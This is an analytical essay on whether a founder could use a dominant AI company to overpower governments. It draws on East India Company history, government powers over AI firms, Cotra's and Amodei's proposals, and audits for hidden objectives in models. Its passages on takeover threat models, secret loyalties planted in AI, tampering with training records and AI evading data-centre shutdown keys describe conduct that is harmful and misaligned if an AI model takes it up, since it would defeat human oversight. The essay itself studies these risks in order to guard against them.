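Some shareholders might be glad to own part of the most powerful organisation in history. A share might be worth $100 if the company stays ordinary, $100,000 if it comes to dominate the world and still pays its shareholders, and nothing if it dominates the world and the founder refuses to pay. With a 1 per cent chance of domination and a 10 per cent chance that the founder would then pay, the share is worth $199 on average. A shareholder who cares only about money should therefore want the company to try, even while expecting the founder not to pay.

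The calculation leaves out shareholders' other losses. As citizens, many would rather keep a government they can vote out than own shares in a company that had replaced it. Most also own shares in other companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which mainly run funds that hold shares in almost every large company, cast about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies. If one company took over the business of all the rest, these funds would gain on one holding and lose on nearly all the others. They have the strongest financial reason to object, but they cannot outvote the founder at companies like SpaceX and Meta.

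Shareholders would probably vote on a merger, a pay award or a new class of shares, each with a plausible business case, and never on whether the company should dominate the world. Tesla's record suggests that they would usually approve such proposals.

### Expiry dates and wider ownership

Investors who want to limit founders' control most often ask for expiry dates on shares with extra votes. Under the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors favours, Musk's extra votes at SpaceX would normally end in June 2033. An expiry date would let the other shareholders replace a founder who had performed badly or become dangerous.

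If AGI arrives before 2033, the expiry date comes too late, and a founder who expected to lose control that year would have a reason to act in 2032. Linking expiry to the abilities of the company's AI would be better in principle, but someone independent would have to measure them, and the founder could keep the best model secret. An expiry date also would not have helped OpenAI's board, because Altman had no extra votes, or Tesla's dissenting shareholders, who were outvoted by a majority that admired Musk.

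In Bostrom's more ambitious "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments all over the world could buy shares. Shares with more votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules for AI. Bostrom prefers this to a national project because property law already exists and many powerful people have reasons to defend it. China's leaders, for example, might feel less need to race against an American company if they owned part of it. An investor who feared that one company would win everything could buy shares in all the contenders.

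Wide ownership could make it harder for a founder to act alone, but only if the votes were spread widely too. In Bostrom's illustration, shares in the top class have 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that some might go to founders. If everyone else had one vote per share, a founder would need only about 0.1 per cent of the company to hold a majority of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed, but founders with extra votes have seldom given them up willingly.

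Critics object that Bostrom's model does not address what happens if a company uses its AGI to seize power. Bostrom mainly relies on the company and its host government to check each other, and the government could put representatives inside the company. But he also wants to make it hard for any government to confiscate the company, partly by spreading its data centres over several countries. Protecting investors from a greedy government in this way would also protect a dangerous founder from a government trying to stop him.

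One of Bostrom's proposals might also work against such a founder. Several foreign countries would each hold a digital key, and the data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries regularly sent approval. Bostrom means this to deter the United States from seizing the company, but the same countries could also shut down the data centres of a company that had stopped obeying anyone. This would work only if the company's AI had not already found a way to run the data centres without their approval.

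## What happened when trading companies ruled territory?

Trading companies have conquered and governed countries, though no AI company has overpowered a state. London merchants founded the largest, the English East India Company, in 1600 to trade in spices, and by the 1850s it governed about two-thirds of India. Its officials made the first conquests against their directors' orders, and the British state tolerated the results for decades before it took over.

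### A company with the right to make war

The Company's first royal charter gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia and let it make laws and punish people who broke them. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. This account comes from Srivastava (2022), *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, a study of the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders.

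The shareholders met every quarter and elected 24 directors, who met about three times a week in London. For much of the 18th century, anyone with £500 of stock had one vote, however much more they owned, so nobody could control the Company the way Musk controls SpaceX. But in practice, a small group of wealthy shareholders with friends in government had most of the influence after 1709, according to *Merchants and States* (Mentz 2018).

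### From hiring out soldiers to collecting taxes

Until the 1740s the Company kept a few hundred soldiers at each of its main Indian ports. Then Britain and France went to war, and their trading companies began fighting each other in southern India. The companies hired out troops to rival claimants to the throne of Arcot, a state on the south-east coast, in return for some of its tax revenue. Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, explains that the British-backed claimant, Muhammad Ali, also borrowed heavily from individual Britons, who took repayment from his taxes when they could. His side won in 1761, but by then he depended on the Company.

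In 1756 Siraj-ud-daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, India's richest province, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it the following January. Clive then plotted with the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who feared the nawab would seize their wealth. They secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, according to Britain's National Army Museum.

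At the battle of Plassey, on June 23, 1757, Clive had about 2,900 men and the nawab had around 50,000. Mir Jafar's troops, a large part of the nawab's army, stayed out of the fighting. A rainstorm had also wet the gunpowder of the nawab's army, while the Company's soldiers had kept theirs dry. Clive won, and Mir Jafar became nawab, dependent on British protection.

The Company deposed him three years later, then fell out with his successor, and defeated the successor and his allies at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, still India's nominal overlord, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes and run its civil administration. Marshall puts the population under its rule at some 20 million and the revenue at about £3 million a year.

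The taxes paid for more soldiers, who could conquer more land to tax. By 1803 the Company had about 200,000 troops, roughly twice as many as the British army, according to the historian William Dalrymple's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (DT Next, 2026). The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 for the early 19th century. Most of these soldiers were Indians serving under British officers.

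The Company needed few people of its own because it hired Indian soldiers, borrowed from Indian bankers and at first collected taxes through the nawabs' own system. Rulers who bought its protection eventually could not do without it, much as Cotra fears governments might come to depend on one company's AI.

The East India Company came to govern more people than lived in Britain, but historians disagree about how willingly Indians took part in its rise. Marshall describes one group who think the British worked their way into prosperous, well-organised states with the help of local elites. Critics of this view, many of them Indian historians, argue that the British engineered the crisis of 1756–57 and took Bengal by force.

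### Officials who worked for themselves

The Company paid its officials in India very little but let them trade within Asia on their own account. Elihu Yale, a governor of Madras, made more than £100,000. Many officials also broke the Company's rules. In 1726 Edward Harrison, a director who had made his own fortune in India, wrote to one of them that "in strictness I ought not to know" what he was doing. Mentz thinks private trade helped the Company by attracting able people and building up its ports.

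It also gave those people interests of their own. After 1709 the directors restricted private dealings between India and London, and Mentz argues that this made officials in Madras less willing to follow orders. When the French captured Madras in 1746, the directors accused their employees there of cowardice. William Monson, the town's second most senior official, blamed the directors, saying they had raised the dividend from 7 to 8 per cent to please shareholders when they should have spent the money on defence.

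Officials could make much more money from war than from trade. After Plassey, the army and the navy each received about £275,000 to share out, and commanders received large presents on top. Clive took about £234,000. Mir Jafar later gave him the rent that the Company owed for land around Calcutta, about £27,000 a year.

When Clive fell out with the directors over this income, he tried to replace them. He spent about £100,000 on Company stock and divided it among friends, because a shareholder with £500 or more of stock had only one vote. He lost the election of 1763, and the directors stopped paying him. But news of another war in Bengal frightened the shareholders, who sent him back to India in 1764 and restored the payments. The one-vote rule had not prevented Clive, who had grown rich through conquest, from buying influence over the company he worked for.

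The directors had not wanted these conquests. They ordered their officials to use troops only for defence and repeatedly warned them not to take territory, because they did not expect the gains to cover the cost. For the shareholders, this caution proved justified. They expected a fortune after 1765 and pushed the dividend up from 6 to 12.5 per cent. On the Company's capital of about £3.2 million, even the higher rate came to only £400,000 a year, while Bengal's taxes brought in about £3 million. Much of the rest went on soldiers, administration and goods to sell in London. By 1772 the Company was running out of money, and it soon cut the dividend back to 6 per cent.

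### Ten months for a reply

A letter from India took about five months to reach London, and a reply took another five. If, when he retook Calcutta in January 1757, Clive had asked for permission to overthrow the nawab, he would have heard back in about November, more than four months after the Battle of Plassey. Officials therefore acted without waiting for approval and explained their decisions afterward. By the time the directors learned of a conquest, the Company might already depend on the taxes from it.

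The directors could dismiss a disobedient official but were reluctant to do so while he was winning a war. In June 1782 Parliament told them to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general. The Company agreed in August but changed its mind in October, because by then he was gaining ground in a war it had nearly lost. Two years later he involved himself in a conflict in Delhi, although the directors had told him to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers". Hastings's excuse, which Srivastava found in the Company's records, was that the Mughal emperor was too weak to count as one of these powers.

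The directors in London lost control because events in India moved faster than their instructions. An AI company's board could lose control in the same way, even though its directors can speak to managers at any time. During an intelligence explosion, a board that met every three months could miss what would normally be years of progress between meetings.

A founder could lose control in the same way. Clive and Hastings were employees who escaped control because they were where the decisions had to be made. In an automated company, the engineers who oversee the AI might be closest to the decisions, or the AI might make those decisions without any people involved.

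### How the British state took control

The state had good financial reasons to leave the Company alone. In 1756 the directors told a minister that the government's duties on Asian goods were worth four times the shareholders' dividend. The Company also lent the government money, and in 1767 it agreed to pay £400,000 a year to settle the state's claim to Bengal's revenue. Dalrymple adds that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned Company stock.

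Parliament intervened when the Company ran short of money. A famine had killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, wars were expensive, and in 1772 a banking crisis spread across Britain. The government could not let the Company fail, because that would have damaged the government's own ability to borrow. In 1773 it lent the Company about £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general with a council of four. In return for the loan, the Company recognised the state's ultimate authority over its territories, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. To help the Company sell its surplus tea, Parliament also let it ship tea directly to America, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

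| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it money and created a governor-general | Its trade, its army and the daily running of Bengal |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, with six government appointees, to direct its policy | Its trade monopoly and its administration in India |
| 1813 | Ended most of its monopoly of trade with India and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | Its monopoly of trade with China and the government of its territories |
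| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and gave the Board full authority | The administration of India, but no trade |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown | Almost nothing, until Parliament dissolved it in 1874 |

The India Act of 1784 also forbade schemes of conquest, but they continued. By 1856 the Company or Indian rulers allied to it governed the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas, as well as much of Burma, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. Like the directors, ministers in London were hampered by slow letters. They also came to accept new wars when they thought Britain would otherwise lose what it already held.

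Parliament had no more success in punishing individuals. The House of Commons impeached Hastings, and his trial in the House of Lords began in 1788. Crowds gathered outside, and tickets sold for as much as £50. The trial lasted seven years and ended in his acquittal.

The state finally took over because the Company had failed at governing. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and large numbers of civilians joined them. The Company's forces and the British army put down the rebellion with great brutality. The Crown took direct control the following year, 85 years after the Regulating Act, and Indians had suffered most of the harm caused by the delay.

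### The Dutch company and Rhodes's company

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, also had a state charter, a monopoly and the right to make war. At its largest it had 50,000 employees and an army of 10,000, according to Fair Observer's *Corporate Power From Armies and Cannons to AI*, and it ruled parts of what is now Indonesia. Its employees traded illegally for their own profit too, and in 1684 the directors sent a committee to Asia to investigate corruption. Its shareholders had even less power than the English ones. The charter had promised them public accounts after ten years, but the Dutch government excused the directors from providing them. War with Britain in the 1780s left the company deep in debt. A new revolutionary government nationalised it in 1796 and let its charter expire at the end of 1799.

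Unlike those two companies, the British South Africa Company had a dominant founder, Cecil Rhodes. He obtained its charter in 1889, and over the next few years its forces conquered most of what is now Zimbabwe. In December 1895 its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led about 500 men into the Transvaal, an independent republic, hoping to start an uprising that Rhodes had helped to plan. They surrendered within days. Rhodes had to resign as prime minister of the neighbouring Cape Colony and leave the company's board for a time, and Britain took command of the company's armed forces. The company went on governing until the 1920s and paid its shareholders no dividend in all that time.

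### How far does the comparison hold?

These companies show that a business can conquer and rule millions of people, and that its shareholders may have little say in this and gain little from it. But they did not come close to dominating the world. The East India Company needed the Royal Navy and British regiments in its wars with France, and after 1793 it had to get its charter renewed every 20 years.

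Unlike the Company, which depended on the state for its legal powers, an AI company that tried to seize power would have no charter allowing it to make war. But the Company's directors grew less willing to admit that their authority came from the state. Srivastava found that in 1698 they had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company, while in the 1770s they spoke only of rights. They even said they would rather refuse the rescue than accept Parliament's terms, but they gave way because they were nearly bankrupt. A company made rich by AI would not have that weakness.

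The Company also did its fighting thousands of miles from Britain. In the early 1800s Parliament remarked that the Company's existence would have threatened "the stability of the state" if its wealth had not been so far away. Its army was in India, but British courts could easily reach its directors and the families and estates of many of its officials. An American AI company that turned against its government would be a much more immediate danger, so officials would have more reason to act early. They could also send police to its offices the same day.

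Technology is the difference that most favours the argument that a company could dominate the world. A company with far better AI than any government would have an advantage over its home state that the East India Company never had, because the Company had no weapons that its own government lacked. In the Company's early conquests both sides used muskets and cannon, and its advantage came from better-drilled infantry, field artillery and supplies. Indian states such as Mysore copied these methods and within a few years were pressing the British hard.

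But no AI company has anything like the Company's army. *Silicon Sovereigns* says that today's technology giants may lack the Company's economic and military power, but arguably have greater cultural and political influence worldwide. Dalrymple is more worried, and compares Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea with the Company directors' decisions about which Indian rulers to fight. But the Company deposed rulers and taxed their subjects, which goes further than withholding a service from one operation.

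Dalrymple concludes that states can control corporations if their leaders have the nerve. Britain's leaders took most of a century to muster the nerve, but they could still control the Company because its army never threatened London and its technology never outpaced the state's. A government facing an intelligence explosion might have only months to act.

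## Could governments stop such a company?

An American AI company that tried to overpower its government would be within easy reach of the police. Forethought argues that, of the kinds of project that might build AGI, a private company is the least likely to grow into a world government, because its home state starts with far more force. The state can also monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to once officials see that it is becoming extremely powerful.

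A government-run project has no such authority above it. Other countries could restrain it only by threatening war or by withholding parts that chipmakers need. A coalition of governments would be even harder to restrain, because it might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals outside.

Some people join an AI company because they want a responsible developer to win the race, but it's often unclear what winning would involve. Less careful developers, some of them abroad, would have similar AI within months. To keep the world safe, the winner would have to stop all of them, which means telling every government what AI development it may allow within its borders. The company would have to either overpower those governments or ask them to stop these developers, in which case the governments would hold the power.

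Forethought's argument depends on somebody checking the project quickly. Forethought speculates that the first project with superintelligence might soon automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. After that, the state's original advantage in force would be worth little. So governments need the legal power to act, and they need to notice the danger and use that power in time.

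### Which powers do governments already have?

Existing American law gives the government broad powers over such a company. Officials can restrict exports of technology with military uses, classify research, refuse to buy from the company, order it to give government work priority, sue to break it up, or prosecute the people who run it. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) also lists cruder methods, such as cutting data centres off from the electricity grid or from semiconductors. Governments have used most of these powers against companies, with very uneven results.

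| Power | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Anthropic's two newest models, June 2026 | Anthropic took them offline the same day |
| Procurement | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | The company lost military business, and courts disagreed about the law |
| Emergency production law | A duty to report very large training runs, October 2023 | The next president revoked it in January 2025 |
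| Antitrust | The US case against Google's search business, October 2020 | In September 2025 a judge refused to break up the company |
| Seizure | President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, April 1952 | The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later |
| Arrest | Telegram's founder, in France, August 2024 | The company agreed within a month to share more data with police |

Antitrust cases move far too slowly to stop a company during an intelligence explosion. The US government spent almost five years on its case against Google and didn't get the break-up it wanted, and it lost a similar case against Meta in November 2025.

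Seizure is faster. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied wartime labour orders. A president who seized an AI company without a clear law behind him might lose in court, as Truman did in 1952 because Congress had not authorised him to take the steel mills. But Truman held the mills for eight weeks before he lost, and a frightened enough Congress could pass a law sooner than that.

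Voting control does not protect a founder from arrest. Pavel Durov owned Telegram and had based it in Dubai, but French police detained him when his plane landed near Paris. SpaceX's charter stops shareholders from dismissing Elon Musk, but it does not bind prosecutors. Musk has already lost a dispute with Brazil, a much weaker state than the United States. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked his social network X for defying court orders and froze Starlink's bank accounts in the country. X complied, and Brazilians could use it again in October. However, Brazil had only closed its own market, which would not disarm a company based elsewhere.

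Singh and Reuel point out that companies can move, or threaten to move, to a country with weaker rules. Data centres are hard to move, so a government can stop a company from using them much more easily than it can get back a copied model, whose weights fit on a few disks. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, but it gave up most of the restrictions by 2000 because the software had spread anyway.

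### The shutdown of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, which it did the same day.

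The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the order had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders. By July 1 it had lifted the remaining controls, still without explaining them (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

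This is the best evidence so far that a government can stop a frontier AI company. Officials sent one letter, and the company obeyed within hours although it thought the order was mistaken. But Anthropic was law-abiding, and it had customers to reassure and a stock market listing to prepare. The order also did little to limit how the company used the models internally, since American employees could apparently keep working with them. That gap matters because a founder planning to seize power would depend on models that had never been used outside the company.

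The government was building a broader system at the same time. In early June President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework, which it called voluntary, for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien reported that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers whom officials had approved, about 20 at first. Officials had also begun deciding which organisations got access to other new models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

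Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got new models with "No law. No process. No oversight."

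A system like this is easy to start or abandon. A president can tighten it overnight or quietly exempt a founder he likes.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over who decides what a military AI may do. Anthropic's contracts barred the armed forces from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, he met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept, but Anthropic refused.

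On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic said Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the main emergency production law, to make the company drop its limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

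A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The month before the appeals court ruled, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

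Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026)).

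American officials already worry that a developer might keep control of AI after the armed forces have bought it, which is also the concern behind secret loyalties. But refusing to buy a product doesn't stop a company from becoming powerful. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer and still sold shares to the public in November. If the aim were to prevent a company from building a decisive lead, ending its contracts would have achieved nothing and left the Pentagon knowing less about what the company was building.

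The case also shows a drawback of relying on the state. The government used a national security power to punish Anthropic, which had threatened no one, for refusing to drop limits that many citizens would support. Courts can restrain such abuse, but they could also slow a government whose fears about a company were justified. More than six months passed between Hegseth's declaration and the appeal ruling.

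### The request about code-breaking

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has the technical staff that the government's main AI testing centre lacks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. That may be why Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to help lead his AI task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it with him.

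VandeHei reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether they all did.

The companies gave a different account in public. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that both had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly and had restricted access to the findings. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

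Officials knew about the discoveries because the companies told them. A founder who wanted to read other governments' messages would have kept them secret. The NSA might have made the same discoveries itself, but it could not have counted on doing so if the company had better AI. If officials did ask for a pause, they seem to have had no reliable way to check that everyone had stopped.

### What China did to Jack Ma

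On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai criticising China's financial regulators. He also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment service Alipay and was about to hold the largest stock market listing in history, which valued the company at more than $300 billion. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the listing was called off the next day. Ma stayed out of public view until late January. Alibaba paid a $2.8 billion fine in 2021, and in 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of its votes would fall from more than half to about 6 per cent.

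The Chinese government thus stripped Ma, one of the world's richest founders, of control over a company with about a billion users. It began doing so ten days after he annoyed it, and he had no independent court to turn to. A determined state can evidently ignore the voting rights that protect founders from their shareholders.

But Ant was a payments and lending business with no technology that threatened the army, and regulators had years of experience with companies like it. Intervening was also expensive. By July 2023 Ant valued itself at about $79 billion, and investors had become wary of other Chinese technology companies. A government competing with a foreign rival will think carefully before it damages its own best companies. In February 2025, with China trying to catch up in AI, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders.

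### When the state needs the company

A government with enough power to stop a company may depend too heavily on its services to do so. In June 2025, during a public feud with Musk, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the Pentagon and NASA needed the services.

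Neither man could carry out his threat without hurting himself, but that falls short of a founder dominating a state. The government could still have seized the rockets. SpaceX's position protected Musk from the milder punishments that governments normally use first, so the government had to choose between doing little and doing something drastic.

AI has begun to create the same kind of dependence in war. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, a military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Next Web (June 2026) reported that Maven was running Claude at the time. If so, the Pentagon was using Claude in the war while declaring it a risk, and the 180 days it allowed for removal suggest that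 Claude was deeply embedded.

Amodei said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. A chief executive who doesn't know how an army is using his product does not command that army. The Pentagon could also switch to a rival's AI, though if one company were far ahead, going six months without its AI might be too dangerous.

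### Friends in government

A founder might not need to resist the state if the officials who would have to stop him owe him something. In February 2025, Musk was leading cost-cutting for the administration he had helped elect. The Financial Times reported that job cuts that month at the US road safety agency removed several of the few people who assessed self-driving cars. The agency was investigating Tesla at the time. Greg Brockman, who had warned Musk in 2017 about building an AGI dictatorship, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting Trump.

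Money and access give a company's leader only limited influence over a government. Musk's influence collapsed within months when he fell out with the president, and leaders of other companies have access too. O'Brien reported that Altman discussed the release of OpenAI's new model with the commerce secretary two days before the company announced it. As long as several rival companies lobby the same officials, each has a reason to warn them about the others.

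The US government might also take a stake in the leading AI companies, an idea Trump raised in June 2026. This could put government representatives on their boards, but it would also give the government a reason to want the companies to grow, much as customs duties on tea gave British ministers a reason to tolerate the East India Company.

### Noticing in time

Officials were slow to notice the danger of AI hacking, but not hopelessly slow. Anthropic announced in April 2026 what its first Mythos model could do, and Trump signed his order on AI oversight about eight weeks later. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, about a year and a half of ordinary progress would happen in those eight weeks. In this case, Anthropic itself had raised the alarm. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, complained that Amodei had gone to Washington and "spiked the cortisol level".

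A company might come to dominate without ever doing anything alarming. It could buy more chips, open robot factories and sell software to the army, and each step would be legal and probably popular. Officials would have to conclude from the overall pattern that the company was becoming too strong, while its economists argued that it was merely successful.

Secrecy makes it harder for governments to stop such a company. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept from the public, and that lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc". Keeping hacking methods secret is sensible. But if only a few officials know what a company's unreleased models can do, the company only has to mislead or win over those few, and Congress, the courts and the press can't correct those officials.

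Still, an attempt to gain more power than the state would be hard to hide. The NSA already examines unreleased models, and large data centres are visible from space. To succeed, a founder would need AI to advance so quickly that officials who were already worried and had the legal power to act could not do so in time. Recent events have made that less likely, but the companies involved cooperated.

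### Selling every model the company uses

Ajeya Cotra thinks that society may come to depend on one company's AI for protection. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she proposes two rules, one of which would require an AI company to offer for sale any model it uses internally.

This would directly reduce the company's lead. The government could use the same AI to inspect the company's products, search for secret loyalties and defend its networks. Rivals could study the model and train their own on its output. The company would keep some advantage if it had more chips, since one with ten times as many as its nearest competitor could run ten times as many copies. But its opponents would no longer be limited to much weaker AI.

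The drawback is that people who wanted to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid could buy the model too. In June 2026 the US government did the opposite of what Cotra recommends. It restricted who could buy the newest models but left the companies largely free to use them. Officials had good reason to worry about hackers, but such a policy widens the gap between a frontier AI company and everyone else whenever it delays a release.

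A narrower rule might avoid the worst problems of both approaches. The company would have to give the government, and perhaps several allied governments, full use of its best internal models before its own researchers could rely on them. Hackers would gain nothing, and officials would not have to inspect the best AI in the world using older models. But rivals and the public would still be behind, and the officials with access would become more powerful.

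### Training AI to obey the law

Cotra's other rule would require companies to train AI to obey the law rather than the company. Such an AI would refuse a founder's order to sabotage the army's computers. Companies would also need internal controls that made it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train it to do otherwise.

A rule that an AI must obey the law offers limited protection, because much of what a founder might do on the way to power is legal. A founder who controlled a legislature could make the rest legal. The AI would also have to decide what the law requires in cases that judges dispute. In 2026, two American courts disagreed about the legality of closely related orders against Anthropic, so an AI asked to obey the law could reasonably have reached either conclusion.

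Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" also shows that governments may want AI that carries out every lawful order, not just AI that never breaks the law. That is a problem because existing law permits some forms of surveillance that would horrify many people, especially if AI could watch everyone at once. A safer rule would forbid AI to help anyone seize power illegally but let it refuse some legal orders.

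### Who would check?

Cotra says both of her rules need a third party to verify that companies comply. For secret loyalties, this means auditing the model and how the company trained it.

Some evidence suggests that such audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. So auditors need more access inside the company than customers get.

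That test was easier than a real audit would be. The teams knew they were looking for something, the model was far weaker than today's, and the researchers gave the successful teams honest records of its training. A founder who had installed a secret loyalty would presumably tamper with those records. An auditor could make this harder by keeping independent logs of every training run from the start, so that any change to a model would leave a trace that someone outside the founder's control could read.

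In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed outside assessments. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, much the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

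Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank that shuts them out breaks the law, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. If a founder ended such an arrangement, the evaluators could at least tell the public, and their sudden removal would itself be a warning. But no single founder has a majority of the votes at either of these two companies. Inspectors are most needed at companies where a founder does have a majority, and those companies face the least internal pressure to admit them.

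### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei wants Congress to make some of these checks compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that frontier AI companies be required to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

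The waiting period would do the most to keep one company from extending its lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI has become good enough to build its own successor in a month. With no waiting period, the leader would be three generations ahead by the time its rival reached the same point. If every company had to wait three months before using a new model to build the next one, each generation would take four months, and the leader would never be more than one generation ahead.

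This works only if inspectors can tell whether a company is secretly using the new model in its research. A company could easily do so, and outsiders would find it hard to detect. An American law also would not bind Chinese companies. None of the measures deals directly with a chief executive who makes the company's AI loyal to himself. Evaluators might discover that loyalty, but only if the law required them to look for it.

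Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The criticism has some force. A large company can afford a testing department and a small one may not be able to, so heavy rules could leave fewer competitors and make it easier for one company to dominate the industry. Exempting companies below the frontier would meet much of that objection. The waiting period itself would set the leaders back most, including Anthropic.

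Objections also come from people who want much less government and from people who want much more. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control, always in the name of safety, security or sharing the wealth. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks oligarchs should not own one.

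### Should a government build AGI instead?

Nationalising AI would remove the risk of a company dominating the world, because no private company would control the technology. Forethought also argues, tentatively, for government control because corporate governance was designed for running businesses and has not been tested as a way of governing political power. By default, a private company's chief executive or board would control its AGI. Once the company had AGI, the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Otherwise, a few large shareholders would control what had become a world government. Democracies at least have some experience of removing powerful people.

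But a government project might give one person the same power with fewer obstacles. A founder who tries to take over the state faces opposition from the army, the police and the courts, while a head of state already commands the army and appoints many of the people who are supposed to investigate him. If he also controlled the only superintelligent AI, he would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. He could make the AI secretly loyal to himself, as a founder could, and classify the evidence.

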